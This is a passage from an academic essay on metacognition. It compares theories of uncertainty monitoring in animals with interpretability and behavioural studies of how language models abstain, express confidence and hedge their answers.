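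Greely, in *Nonconceptual Metacognition*, reaches a similar position through reality testing, the ability to tell what one is perceiving from what one is imagining or remembering. Greely argues that this ability is metacognitive and that creatures without mental-state concepts have it. Greely explains it by sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways in which sensations change as a creature moves. For example, an animal's view of a real rock shifts when the animal turns its head, but its memory of a rock does not. A first-order theorist could answer that the animal only has to learn which rocks are present, not to classify a state as a memory.

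### Model-based and model-free metacognition

Carruthers and Williams moved towards this middle position in 2022. They distinguished model-based metacognition, which uses at least a simplified model of the thinker's own mind, from model-free metacognition, which represents some of the thinker's own mental states or processes without such a model. This differs from the use of "model-free" in research on reward learning, where it describes a system that does not represent what causes what. A creature with a detailed model of its surroundings could still have only model-free metacognition.

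They still rejected opt-out tests as evidence that animals have even a simple model of their own minds, mainly because Nicholson and colleagues had found a near-zero correlation between such tests and explicit judgments of confidence. They also rejected some proposed cases of model-free metacognition, but accepted two.

The first change Carruthers and Williams made was to accept that some signals in curiosity, interest and failed memory searches represent not knowing. In 2019, they had held that such states respond to ignorance without representing it. In their example, a hungry bird searches its memory for hidden food, finds nothing and is moved to look for it by a state whose content is "where food is". By 2022, they thought these states also involve a representation whose content is "unknown".

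The change makes sense if failing to find a memory produces its own signal. If the bird merely lacked a memory and behaved accordingly, it would be like a form with an empty box, and the 2019 argument would still apply. If the failed search produces a signal that triggers further searching, that signal is like the words "not known" written in the box. The signal is also hard to interpret as registering a fact about the world, because the food is in a definite place whether or not the bird knows where.

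This concession may also apply to Hampton's experiment, in which monkeys chose whether to take a memory test before they saw it. A monkey that searched its memory for the picture and failed could decline the test because of the signal produced by the failed search. The concession applies less easily to the tests with sparse and dense dots, because the monkey can see the pattern and there may be no failed search. The explanation in terms of risk could still apply to those tests.

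The other signal that Carruthers and Williams accepted concerns mental effort. Many animals can decide how much attention to give a task. Carruthers and Williams argue that these decisions depend on appraising a signal that represents how much the animal is using its executive resources, the limited capacities for holding information in mind and directing attention. The signal is an analogue magnitude, meaning that it increases with the quantity it represents, as the height of mercury in a thermometer increases with temperature.

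Suppose a monkey is making a judgment about a display of dots, and concentrating raises its chance of being right from 0.6 to 0.9. If the food it gets for a right answer has a value of 10, concentrating gains 3 on average. This is worthwhile if the effort has a value of −2, but not if the monkey is already busy with another task and the effort has a value of −4. The dots and the food are the same in both situations, but the demand on the monkey's resources differs. A signal that tracks this demand therefore tracks something about the monkey's own cognition. One can ask whether language models that can use more or less computation on a problem have a similar signal.

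The monkey's effort signal meets Shea's definition if its function is to register how heavily the monkey's resources are engaged, and if that engagement is always what makes continuing more unpleasant in one situation than in another. A first-order theorist might say that the monkey simply finds continuing unpleasant, but this describes how the signal feels or what it leads the monkey to do, and doesn't explain why the unpleasantness varies. Effort is a better example than reliability, because an estimate of reliability can usually also serve as an estimate of how likely something in the world is to be true.

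### Four readings of the same behaviour

Proust's and Shea's accounts describe different mechanisms only if processing cues can affect behaviour without any signal whose function is to register how the process is going. To test this, experimenters would have to alter the signal itself and see whether control changes. This is difficult in an animal without also altering the memory or percept.

Shea and colleagues suggest an experiment that would help test the conceptual reading. Experimenters would train an animal to bet on its answers, then reverse the rewards so that betting is rewarded after decisions that are probably wrong instead of those that are probably right. An animal that can work out what its confidence signals mean should be able to learn the new rule. Ordinary reward learning might also achieve this after many trials, so learning the rule quickly would be stronger evidence than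 learning it slowly.

The table lists what each reading requires, who accepts it as sufficient for metacognition, and what would count against it as an explanation of a particular behaviour.

| Reading | What must be present | Who holds that it suffices for metacognition | What would tell against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order control | Estimates of what each action will bring, and a choice based on them | Smith and colleagues at times, when they treat executive control as metacognitive; Carruthers and Williams deny it | Choices follow ease or speed of processing even when the answer and its expected payoff stay the same |
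| Procedural metacognition | Cues from the cognitive activity, a learned standard, and a feeling that guides control | Proust | Changing the ease or speed of processing has no effect on choices, or only subjects with mental-state concepts can use these cues |
| Nonconceptual metarepresentation | A signal whose function is to register a property of a cognitive process, and a process that uses it | Shea and colleagues; Greely, for reality testing; Carruthers and Williams since 2022, for signals of not knowing and of effort | The signal follows the stimulus or the expected reward when an experiment separates these from the process, or altering the signal leaves control unchanged |
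| Conceptual metarepresentation | A judgment about one's own mind that uses a concept such as belief or uncertainty | All of them | The subject cannot learn the reversed betting rule, or behaves just as well when a second task occupies its ability to judge mental states |

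## How language models decide whether to answer or abstain

Experimenters can alter internal signals far more freely in a neural network than in an animal, because software can read and overwrite every activation. Researchers have used this freedom to study abstention, or declining to answer, and have found two kinds of signal that affect it. One depends on whether a name in the question is familiar, and the other on how strongly the network favours one answer over the alternatives.

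### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied what happens inside Google's Gemma 2 models when a question names something the model cannot recall facts about. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses the model's activations as a sum of a few components chosen from many thousands. Each component, or feature, is a fixed direction in activation space, and researchers infer what it responds to from the texts that activate it.

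The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then looked for features that were active for one group and inactive for the other, and kept the ones that separated the two groups most clearly across all four types of name. These were in the middle layers. The "unknown" feature was active for an invented player, Wilson Brown, and for "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

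Ferrando and colleagues used activation steering, which adds a vector to a network's activations while it runs, to test whether the features affect behaviour. They had found the features in the base model, which had learned only to continue text, but they steered the chat version, whose further training included examples of declining to answer. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smaller Gemma model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model decline slightly less often, and in one example it made up an answer about Wilson Brown.

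The added vectors were about twice as large as the activations, so these results show what the features can do when pushed far beyond their usual strength. Better evidence about normal operation comes from an experiment in which the researchers altered the network so that no part of it could write along the "unknown" direction. The altered network declined far fewer questions. The "unknown" feature also interferes with recall by making later parts of the network attend less to the name, which is where they normally get facts about it.

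### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the network from features that are easier to interpret, used it to map which features influenced which others on a given question, and tested the map by changing features in the original network.

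Researchers asked a language model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model didn't recognise the name, so it apologised and declined to answer. A map of the model's features showed that a user's question in the chat format activates "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology. Features for unfamiliar names also seem to be on by default when a name appears, and they push the same way. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate others for known entities and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

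Strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes made the model output words such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and the other changes had to be large to have an effect. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

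The circuit can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not available. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

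### What the familiarity signal tracks

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that their features encode a form of self-knowledge, because they sorted the names by what the model could recall. But a feature that registered only how common a name was would separate the two groups nearly as well, since the names a model can recall facts about are mostly names that appeared often in its training text. In the Karpathy error, the name was common but the model could not produce a correct paper, and the features still responded to the name, as they would if they registered only how common it was.

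Familiarity looks like one of Hampton's public mechanisms, because someone with a copy of the training text could count how often each name appears and predict fairly well which questions the model would decline. A model trained on other text would find other names familiar, but that shows only that the signal depends on the network's history, not that it reflects how an attempt at recall is going.

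Hampton's monkeys met a stricter standard, because they declined the memory test on some trials and took it on others even when the delay was the same. A language model would meet the same standard if it answered one question about Karpathy and declined another, depending on whether it could recall the particular fact. A feature that responds the same way to his name in both questions could not produce this difference. Ferrando and colleagues also found features that seem to represent uncertainty and that predict wrong answers, and these are better candidates for producing it.

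### Confidence and abstention in GPT-4o

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied how strongly a network prefers an answer. They gave four models (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B) 1,000 factual questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. One question asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and offered Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno (the right answer), Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. The models had to reply with a single digit.

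In the first round, the model had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to the digit it chose, which is a form of output-based confidence. The raw probabilities were much too high, so the researchers calibrated them on 1,000 separate questions by dividing the network's scores for the options by a constant (4.1 for GPT-4o). With only two options, this would change a raw split of 98 to 2 per cent into 72 to 28.

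In the second round, the model saw the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o had got 63.7 per cent right in the first round. Now it got 30.0 per cent right and 13.4 per cent wrong, and abstained on the remaining 56.6 per cent. The lower its confidence in a question had been in the first round, the more likely it was to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

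chance of abstaining = 1 / (1 + e^((c − T) / s)),

where c is confidence, T is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time, and s sets how gradual the change is. They put T at about 77 per cent and s at about 20 points. At 57 per cent confidence, the curve gives a 73 per cent chance of abstaining, and even at 97 per cent confidence it gives 27 per cent.

The researchers tested whether other factors better explained the abstentions, including how hard the question was for GPT-4o over 20 runs, how closely text from Wikipedia matched it, and features of its topic and wording. Confidence had an effect about ten times larger than any of these. But confidence alone left much unexplained, scoring 0.106 on a scale where 0 means no better than predicting the average abstention rate for every question and 1 means perfect prediction.

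### The cost of an error

If abstaining scores zero and an error is L times as bad as a right answer is good, the opt-out rule sets the confidence threshold for answering, T, at L / (1 + L). Solving for L gives T / (1 − T), so a threshold of 77 per cent corresponds to an L of about 3.3.

This ratio is uncertain because it depends on which regression is used. The regression that uses confidence alone has an intercept of 2.746 and a slope of −4.871, which puts the threshold at 2.746 / 4.871, or 56 per cent, and the ratio at 1.3. The regression that adds all the other predictors puts the threshold close to 77 per cent when those predictors are at their average values.

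Neither ratio makes GPT-4o's choices optimal. If a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, its second-round choices scored an average of 0.300 − 0.134L per question. Answering every question, as it did in the first round, would have scored 0.637 − 0.363L. With L at 3.3, GPT-4o scored −0.14 and would have done better by always abstaining. With L at 1.3, it scored 0.13 and would have done better by always answering, for 0.17. Its choices beat both policies only if L is between about 1.5 and 2.2. The ratio therefore describes where the curve lies and is not evidence that the model weighs the penalty for errors.

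The result was poor mainly because GPT-4o, unlike Hampton's monkeys, did not choose well which questions to decline. It declined more than half of them, yet its accuracy on the rest was only 69 per cent, up from 64 per cent on all the questions in the first round. If its first-round accuracy on the questions it later chose to answer was also about 69 per cent, it must have answered about 60 per cent of the declined questions correctly in that round.

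The other models had quite different thresholds. The last column of the table gives the cost ratio that corresponds to each threshold under the opt-out rule.

| Model | Right when it had to answer | Abstained when allowed to | Right when it chose to answer | Threshold | Implied cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 69% | 77% | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 82% | 77% | 74% | 2.9 |
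| Qwen 80B | 66% | 44% | 71% | 68% | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 57% | 38% | 0.6 |

Kumaran and colleagues left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4 per cent of the questions.

The wording of the second-round prompt may have affected all these figures. It warned that some questions might have no correct answer, told the model to choose the fifth option if it did not see a clearly correct one, and added "It's better to be safe than sorry." Every question had a correct answer. The prompt encouraged caution, which would raise the thresholds. It also made the fifth option a judgment about the question, that none of the four answers is right. As with the capuchins' "middle" response, competent use of an extra category is not evidence of monitoring one's own uncertainty.

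### Steering confidence

Kumaran and colleagues then tried to change the model's confidence directly. They used Gemma 3 27B because researchers can access its internal activations. From the questions Gemma had answered correctly, they took 25 on which it strongly preferred answering to abstaining and 25 on which it only slightly preferred answering. They subtracted the average activations for the second group from those for the first to get a "high-confidence" vector, and reversed it to get a "low-confidence" one. They then added these vectors to the activations on 500 other questions, scaled to at most 6 per cent of the activations' usual size.

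Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28 per cent of the questions. With the strongest low-confidence steering it abstained on 66.5 per cent, and with the strongest high-confidence steering on 7.0 per cent. Steering had the largest effect in the middle layers.

The researchers attributed 67 per cent of steering's effect to a shift of probability from the abstention option to the four answers, and 26 per cent to a change in how likely Gemma was to abstain at a given level of confidence. They concluded that steering works mainly by changing confidence and leaves the decision rule largely unchanged.

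The experiment shows that a direction inside Gemma controls how readily it answers. The evidence that this direction represents confidence in the answer is weaker, because the researchers built the vector partly from the probability of abstaining, which averaged 12 per cent in the high-confidence group and 27 per cent in the low-confidence group. A vector that represented only readiness to abstain, regardless of how reliable the answer was, would also have separated the two groups.

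Dividing the effect into parts has the same problem. The measure of confidence that explained 67 per cent of the effect includes the change in the probability of the abstention option. Gemma always gave the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstention was the most probable. The 67 per cent is therefore largely a result of how the model picks its output.

Steering also had a much larger effect on how many questions Gemma answered than on which ones. As the share of questions Gemma answered rose from 33.5 to 93 per cent, its accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2 to 53.7 per cent. If the vector had made Gemma more sensitive to its own errors, accuracy should have been much higher when it answered only a third of the questions.

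### Competition between the options

Kumaran and colleagues listed the abstention option beside the answers, so a network could abstain through response competition. Under Hampton's rules, abstaining this way does not count as evidence of metacognition.

A network gives each option a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the four answers to a question score 6, 5, 5 and 5, and abstaining scores 5.5. The network picks the first answer because it has the highest score. On another question, the answers score 3, 2, 2 and 2, and abstaining still scores 5.5, so the network abstains without assessing whether its best answer is reliable.

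The same example may help explain why Gemma's first-round activations, before it had any option to abstain, predicted its later abstentions better than its output-based or stated confidence did. The extra information in the activations was not about whether the answer was correct, and the researchers could not identify it. In the example, the leading answer to each question has a first-round probability of 48 per cent, because probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. The overall level of the scores does not affect those probabilities, but it determines whether abstaining wins, so it is one candidate for the extra information. Experimenters could reduce this effect by offering the choice to abstain before the answers appear, as Hampton did with his monkeys.

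### Instructed thresholds

In the last round, Kumaran and colleagues gave the model a confidence threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They told it to estimate silently, from 0 to 100, how likely its answer was to be correct. If the estimate was above the threshold, the model was to give its answer. Otherwise it was to choose "5", which meant asking a better-informed model for advice. The prompt did not suggest that the questions might be faulty, so "5" could no longer mean "none of these is right".

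GPT-4o abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. The researchers summarised its behaviour by the stated threshold at which it would abstain half the time, given its first-round confidence c:

−97.6 + 1.80 × c.

At 80 per cent confidence, the formula gives −97.6 + 144, or about 46, so GPT-4o abstained half the time when the stated threshold was only 46. A model that followed the instruction exactly would answer until the threshold passed 80. At a threshold of 80, GPT-4o would abstain about three-quarters of the time. Below about 54 per cent confidence, the formula gives a negative number, so GPT-4o would abstain more often than not even when instructed to abstain only if its confidence was below zero.

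DeepSeek came closest to following the instruction. When the threshold was 80 per cent confidence, its halfway point was 76, compared with 67 for Qwen and 54 for Gemma. Gemma at first barely responded to the instruction, so the researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question when the threshold was 100. Gemma's sensitivity to a threshold therefore depends heavily on the prompt's wording.

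Kumaran and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of a two-stage process in which the network forms a confidence signal and then compares it with a threshold. They argue that the instruction acts mainly on the comparison, because confidence from the first round still predicted abstention well at every threshold. But they measured that confidence in a separate run whose prompt did not mention a threshold, so the instruction could not have affected it. When they measured confidence in the run with the instruction, the threshold had already changed it. The probabilities of the four answers then predicted abstention almost by themselves, and the stated threshold added little. The two-stage model describes the pattern of choices well, but the experiment does not show that the network carries out these two stages.

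### Stated confidence

If a model abstained only because no answer had a high enough probability, a separate judgment of how likely its answer was to be right should not help predict its abstentions. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by showing each model the question, the options and its own first-round answer, and asking for its verbal confidence, a rating of the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

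Verbal confidence correlated only moderately with output-based confidence, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A standard measure of this sensitivity is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50 per cent means no sensitivity. For GPT-4o, this chance was 75 per cent for output-based confidence and 55 per cent for verbal confidence. For Gemma, the figures were 63 and 53 per cent.

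Verbal confidence independently predicted abstention in all four models, both when the models chose freely and when they had a stated threshold. In GPT-4o's free choices, it predicted abstention about as well as output-based confidence did, and the two measures together predicted it better than either alone.

This matters because the procedural and metarepresentational readings both require a signal that carries information beyond the strength of the evidence for each answer. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the result using the neuroscientists Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw's distinction between confidence based on the same evidence as the choice and confidence based on a separate evaluation of it. In their view, the models have both. As further support, they fitted linear formulas to Gemma's activations just before it answered. The formulas accounted for 58 per cent of the variation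 in output-based confidence and 39 per cent of the variation in verbal confidence, and the two predictions overlapped only partly. Activations at the end of the question, before the options, predicted neither. This distinguishes the signal from familiarity, which is available as soon as the network has processed a name.

Training may also have taught the models to express doubt about certain types of question, such as those about obscure prizes, and this could explain both the low ratings and the abstentions. The ratings barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so they are a poor monitor, whatever else they predict. The researchers controlled for the topic and wording of the questions, but only through ten summary measures that captured 23 per cent of the variation in them. Their result shows that abstention depends on more than the probabilities of the answers, but it does not establish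 whether the additional influence is an evaluation of the answer.

### A signal with more than one use

*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* (2026) tests whether a model from Meta has an uncertainty signal that serves several purposes, as a representation of reliability would. The researchers first found directions in the network's activations that varied with its uncertainty while it answered multiple-choice questions. They then checked whether the same directions were involved when the model stated its confidence or chose whether to delegate a question.

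The directions carried over to other sets of questions and to both of these tasks. Steering the model along them changed how often it delegated. This method avoids the main weakness of the Gemma experiment because the researchers identified the directions from uncertainty about answers before testing them on delegation.

Removing the directions had weaker and more selective effects. The directions are enough to influence delegation, but other signals in the network can evidently serve some of the same functions. The steering results also do not show how much the model relies on these directions without intervention.

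Ferrando and colleagues found their features in a model that had not yet learned to decline, and concluded that later training reused this existing mechanism to control abstention. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* similarly proposes that models already contain weak information about how uncertain their answers are, and that further training mostly changes how they use it, connecting it to confidence reports and to delegation.

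### How often current models guess

The models in these experiments are no longer the strongest, but newer ones still differ widely in how readily they abstain. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the independent AI evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions with no answer choices. The firm measures how readily a model guesses with a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions.

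In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a guessing rate of 92 per cent on its test. The newer GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51 per cent and was only modestly more accurate. In late October, the lowest guessing rates were 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for its Gemini 4 Carbon.

The firm also publishes a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54, which with its guess rate implies that it got about 59 per cent of the questions right and 5 per cent wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got more right, 68 per cent, but had a lower net score of 46. It must therefore have got about 22 per cent wrong, which means it guessed on roughly 70 per cent of the questions it did not get right.

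A threshold alone can produce differences this large. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of being right on each of 40 questions, 60 per cent on each of another 30 and 20 per cent on each of the last 30, and its confidence always matches these chances.

| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guess rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 20 |
| 50% | 54 | 16 | 30 | 35% | 38 |
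| 70% | 36 | 4 | 60 | 6% | 32 |

The model has the same knowledge and signal in every row. A right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses and declining scores zero, so by the opt-out rule a threshold of 50 per cent gives the highest net score.

A model can also have a low guess rate because it declines almost every question. In September, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1 per cent. The rate also depends on sensitivity, because a model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones must either guess often or decline many questions it could have answered correctly. Some of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra may therefore reflect better sensitivity rather than greater willingness to abstain, and the published figures do not separate the two.

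### Which reading fits abstention

Language model researchers use "metacognition" for many different things. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) report that the field has no clear definition of the term. They also report that some studies credit models with abilities like metacognition, while others find models' confidence judgments far from effective. We can ask more precisely what abstention involves by using the four readings of animal behaviour.

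We can explain the familiarity circuit without any of the three metacognitive readings. The model declines when a name is unfamiliar because training linked unfamiliar names to declining. The circuit is even simpler than the first-order control that Carruthers and Williams describe, since none of the features that Lindsey and colleagues identified estimates the outcome of answering or declining. This conclusion would have to change if the features tracked successful recall among equally common names.

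A first-order reading also works well for the multiple-choice experiments. The probability a network gives to "Michael Sugeno" can represent how likely Sugeno is to have won the award, which is a fact about the award. Competition with the fifth option could then produce abstention without any signal about the network's own processing. The first-order reading fits the Llama directions less well, because the same signal varied with uncertainty about the answer and also affected stated confidence and delegation.

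The procedural reading fits the signal, threshold and action involved in abstention. The signal arises from the activity of choosing, like the margin between two counts in Proust's accumulator model, and training could supply the learned standard it is compared against. But we lack evidence that models have a conscious noetic feeling, which is central to Proust's account. If procedural metacognition only requires a signal with the right function, abstention is a reasonable candidate. To strengthen the case, researchers would have to show that a model abstains more when processing becomes harder but the evidence for the answer stays the same. Kumaran and colleagues did not separate processing difficulty from strength of evidence.

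The Llama results are the best evidence for nonconceptual metarepresentation, because several processes use the signal and altering it changes how the network controls its behavior. But the signal could instead represent how likely each option is to be correct, with the spread between them as a margin of error, just as the variance in a group of neurons' activity could be about the length of a line. A signal of failed recall, like the "unknown" signal that Carruthers and Williams accept in animals, would be harder to interpret this way. The known-entity features come close, but they respond to the name before the network has tried to recall the particular fact.

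These experiments do not require the conceptual reading. The model could produce its verbal ratings by assessing whether the displayed answer was right, just as it could assess someone else's answer, without representing any state of its own. This holds even though the ratings use words such as "likely" and the prompt told the model that the answer was its own.

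## Confidence reports in people and hedging in language models

A monkey can decline a hard test, and a language model can abstain, without expressing doubt in words. People also say things like "I think it was a Tuesday" or "I'd check that" when nobody has offered them a way to decline. Because Shea and colleagues think that simple, unconscious metacognition already lets people and animals give less weight to unreliable information, they have to explain what expressing doubt in words adds.

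### What the words are for

Their explanation is that ordinary learning within one person can discover which internal signals go with success and adjust behaviour to them without conscious thought, but it has no access to the signals in anyone else's head. Suppose two hunters glimpse a rabbit and disagree about where it went. The one with the clearer view should have more say, but neither can sense how clear the other's view was. If each says how sure they are, the pair can weigh the two impressions much as one brain weighs sight against touch.

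Shea and colleagues therefore add system 2 metacognition to the simple system 1 kind, which works within one person. System 2 selects some of the information in system 1 and puts it in a form people can report, so that it can guide several people working together. They contrast this with the idea that explicit metacognition exists for mindreading. They caricature the difference with two hunters. Mindreading lets the first infer that the second has seen a rabbit, while explicit metacognition lets the second say that his view of the rabbit is good.

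Their claim has a modest form, that confidence reports help people coordinate, and a bolder one, that the ability to make such reports evolved for this purpose and people only later came to use it when thinking alone. The evidence they cite mostly supports the modest form. For example, mock jurors rely considerably on a witness's confidence and on how well that confidence has matched the witness's accuracy. To test the theory further, they suggest giving people an unfamiliar joint task and preventing them from talking about their confidence. This should harm their performance in a way that preventing them from talking about the task itself does not.

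### Three jobs for explicit metacognition

On this account, one of the three functions of explicit metacognition is to make an internal signal available for report, as when someone says "I'm fairly sure" based on how clearly they glimpsed something.

People also work out what a confidence signal implies. Low confidence might be a reason to try harder, start again or give less weight to a colleague's opinion, and the signal alone does not determine which. People in Schwarz's experiment did this kind of interpretation when they blamed the music for their difficulty in recalling examples.

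People infer confidence from several weak cues when they have no single signal to report. Someone who has just seen a dim shape can report how clear it looked, but someone predicting how easily they will learn a list of words has to guess from cues such as how familiar the words are. Shea and colleagues expect direct reports to match accuracy more closely, because inference leaves more room for error. Inference also takes up working memory, and they cite evidence that busy people stop combining several cues and rely on a single summary.

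### What a pair gains by sharing confidence

In 2010 Bahador Bahrami and colleagues measured the benefit of talking about confidence. Two people each saw two brief displays of striped patches and each decided which display contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. When they disagreed, they discussed it and gave a joint answer. Pairs with similar eyesight for the task did better than their better member alone, even without feedback on their answers, but when the two had very different eyesight, the pair did worse than its better member.

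A simple model explains both results. Let d be the true difference in contrast. Each person's impression of it varies randomly around d with standard deviation σ, and the person's sensitivity is s = 1/σ. Suppose each person reports their impression divided by σ, which is called a z-score. Its average is s × d and its standard deviation is 1. If the pair add their z-scores and go with the sign of the total, the total averages (s1 + s2) × d. Because the two errors are independent, its variance is 2 and its standard deviation is √2. The sensitivity of the pair is therefore

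(s1 + s2) / √2.

If the two members have sensitivities of 1 and 0.8, the pair's sensitivity is 1.8 / √2, or about 1.27, which is higher than either member's. If they have sensitivities of 1 and 0.3, the pair's is only 0.92, which is lower than the better member's. Talking helps only if the weaker member's sensitivity is at least √2 − 1, or about 41 per cent, of the stronger one's.

The unequal pair does badly because a z-score doesn't show how good the observer is. The weaker member's impressions are mostly noise, but noise can still produce large z-scores, and the pair counts them as if they came from the stronger member. Dividing each impression by σ² instead of σ would avoid this by reducing the weaker member's influence. The pair's sensitivity would then be √(s1² + s2²), or 1.28 for the first pair and 1.04 for the second, so a pair would never do worse than its stronger member alone.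 Shea and colleagues leave open whether people's reports have a format like this. A listener who hears only "I'm very sure" also needs to know how reliable the speaker is when sure, which is part of the second job.

### Learning what the words mean

Groups can teach their members what such signals mean. Shea and colleagues mention a task in which people name as many animals as they can. Someone can learn from others that, when no more names come to mind, it helps to go through farm animals, then pets. People can also discuss whether seeing something easily shows that they have seen it before. Such advice can be useful even when people know little about the processes involved. For example, people are badly wrong about what information they use to catch a ball, but they can still tell a teammate how sure they are of catching it.

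Cecilia Heyes, one of Shea's co-writers, developed this idea with Dan Bang and others in *Knowing Ourselves Together* (2020). They argued that people may learn from their culture how to tell metacognitive signals apart, interpret them and communicate them, instead of inheriting these skills genetically. The 2014 article had already said that large differences between cultures, late development or dependence on teaching would count against a genetic origin. Heyes and her colleagues can accept the late development and cultural variation that Carruthers and Williams cite against metacognition in animals, since cultural learning would produce both. The idea also fits the finding that young children's spoken confidence matched their choices to skip questions after researchers taught them words for their uncertainty.

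A child who learns the phrase "not sure" probably already has a signal of uncertainty to attach it to, whereas a language model first learns the phrase from text, where it expresses the writers' uncertainty.

### Three sources of a hedge

Suppose someone asks a model when a minor medieval nobleman was born, and it answers "probably around 1340". This is a hedge, an answer whose wording signals doubt, and it could have at least three sources.

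A language model's hedging may reflect the style of its training text rather than its uncertainty. Historians usually write "probably around" when they give medieval birth dates, so the phrase is a likely continuation whether or not the model has the date right. In their survey, Liu and colleagues report a general form of this objection, that apparent metacognition in models is a by-product of reproducing patterns in their training text.

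Hedging can also come from a policy set by later training. Developers train models on examples of good answers and on ratings of the models' own answers, and can reward cautious or decisive wording in general. They can also put an instruction to hedge in the prompt.

The hedge could also depend on an internal signal, some activation that varies with the chance that the year is wrong and makes the model more likely to write "probably". These sources can combine, because training could teach a network to use a phrase it learned from historians only when such a signal is present. To separate them, researchers can test whether hedges follow the model's uncertainty, whether they change with training when the underlying text stays the same, and whether altering an internal signal changes the wording.

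### Do hedges match uncertainty?

The usual way to measure the match comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They asked a model the same question 20 more times and took the share of answers that did not contradict the first as the model's intrinsic confidence. A second model rated how decisive the first answer sounded, from 0 to 1, and its ratings agreed well with people's judgments of phrases such as "highly likely". For an answer that makes a single claim,

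faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|.

If 14 of the 20 new answers agree with "1340", confidence is 0.7. Stating the year flatly has a decisiveness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.7. A hedge that sounds about 60 per cent sure has a faithfulness of 0.9. Unlike calibration, faithfulness does not depend on accuracy, so a model that gives the same wrong year every time is faithful when it states that year flatly.

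Yona and colleagues averaged the scores so that every level of confidence counted equally, which gives a model that always sounds certain a score of 0.5. The GPT and Gemini models of the time scored between 0.52 and 0.57 without special instructions, because they did not hedge at all. When told to hedge if uncertain, Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on questions about obscure topics, but most scores barely changed. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and stated others without hedging even though they kept changing them.

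*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the measurement with 16 models and ten sets of questions. Without instructions to hedge, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. With the best of several prompts for each set of questions, they averaged between 0.50 and 0.62, and the prompt's wording made little difference.

These gains are weaker evidence than they seem. A model that gave every answer in a tone that sounds 50 per cent sure, whatever its confidence, would score 0.75, because the gap between its decisiveness and its confidence would never exceed 0.5 and would average 0.25. The highest score in the *MetaFaith* comparison, for any model and any set of questions, was 0.72. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 could therefore come from hedging a little more often at random.

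The correlation between decisiveness and confidence is more informative because hedging everything equally does not raise it. Across the prompts and sets of questions, it was clearly above zero for only two of the 16 models. Both belong to a group of five that started from Llama 3.1 8B, a network trained only to continue text. Meta trained it further to make a chat model, and the Allen Institute for AI trained it in three successive stages to make Tulu 3.

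| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Score without instructions | Score with best prompts | Correlation of decisiveness with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Meta's chat model | 0.52 | 0.60 | −0.09 |
| Tulu 3, after example answers | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 0.40 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Tulu 3, final | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

The five versions learned from the same initial text, so later training must have caused the differences between them, which is good evidence that policy affects hedging. The original network had the highest correlation, which suggests that a hedging style learned from human writing can follow a model's uncertainty, perhaps because people hedge about the kinds of facts that models also get wrong. But the correlation compares averages for whole sets of questions, so it is weak evidence about single answers.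 A similar network from the Qwen family also had a correlation of only 0.14.

### A model's own vocabulary of doubt

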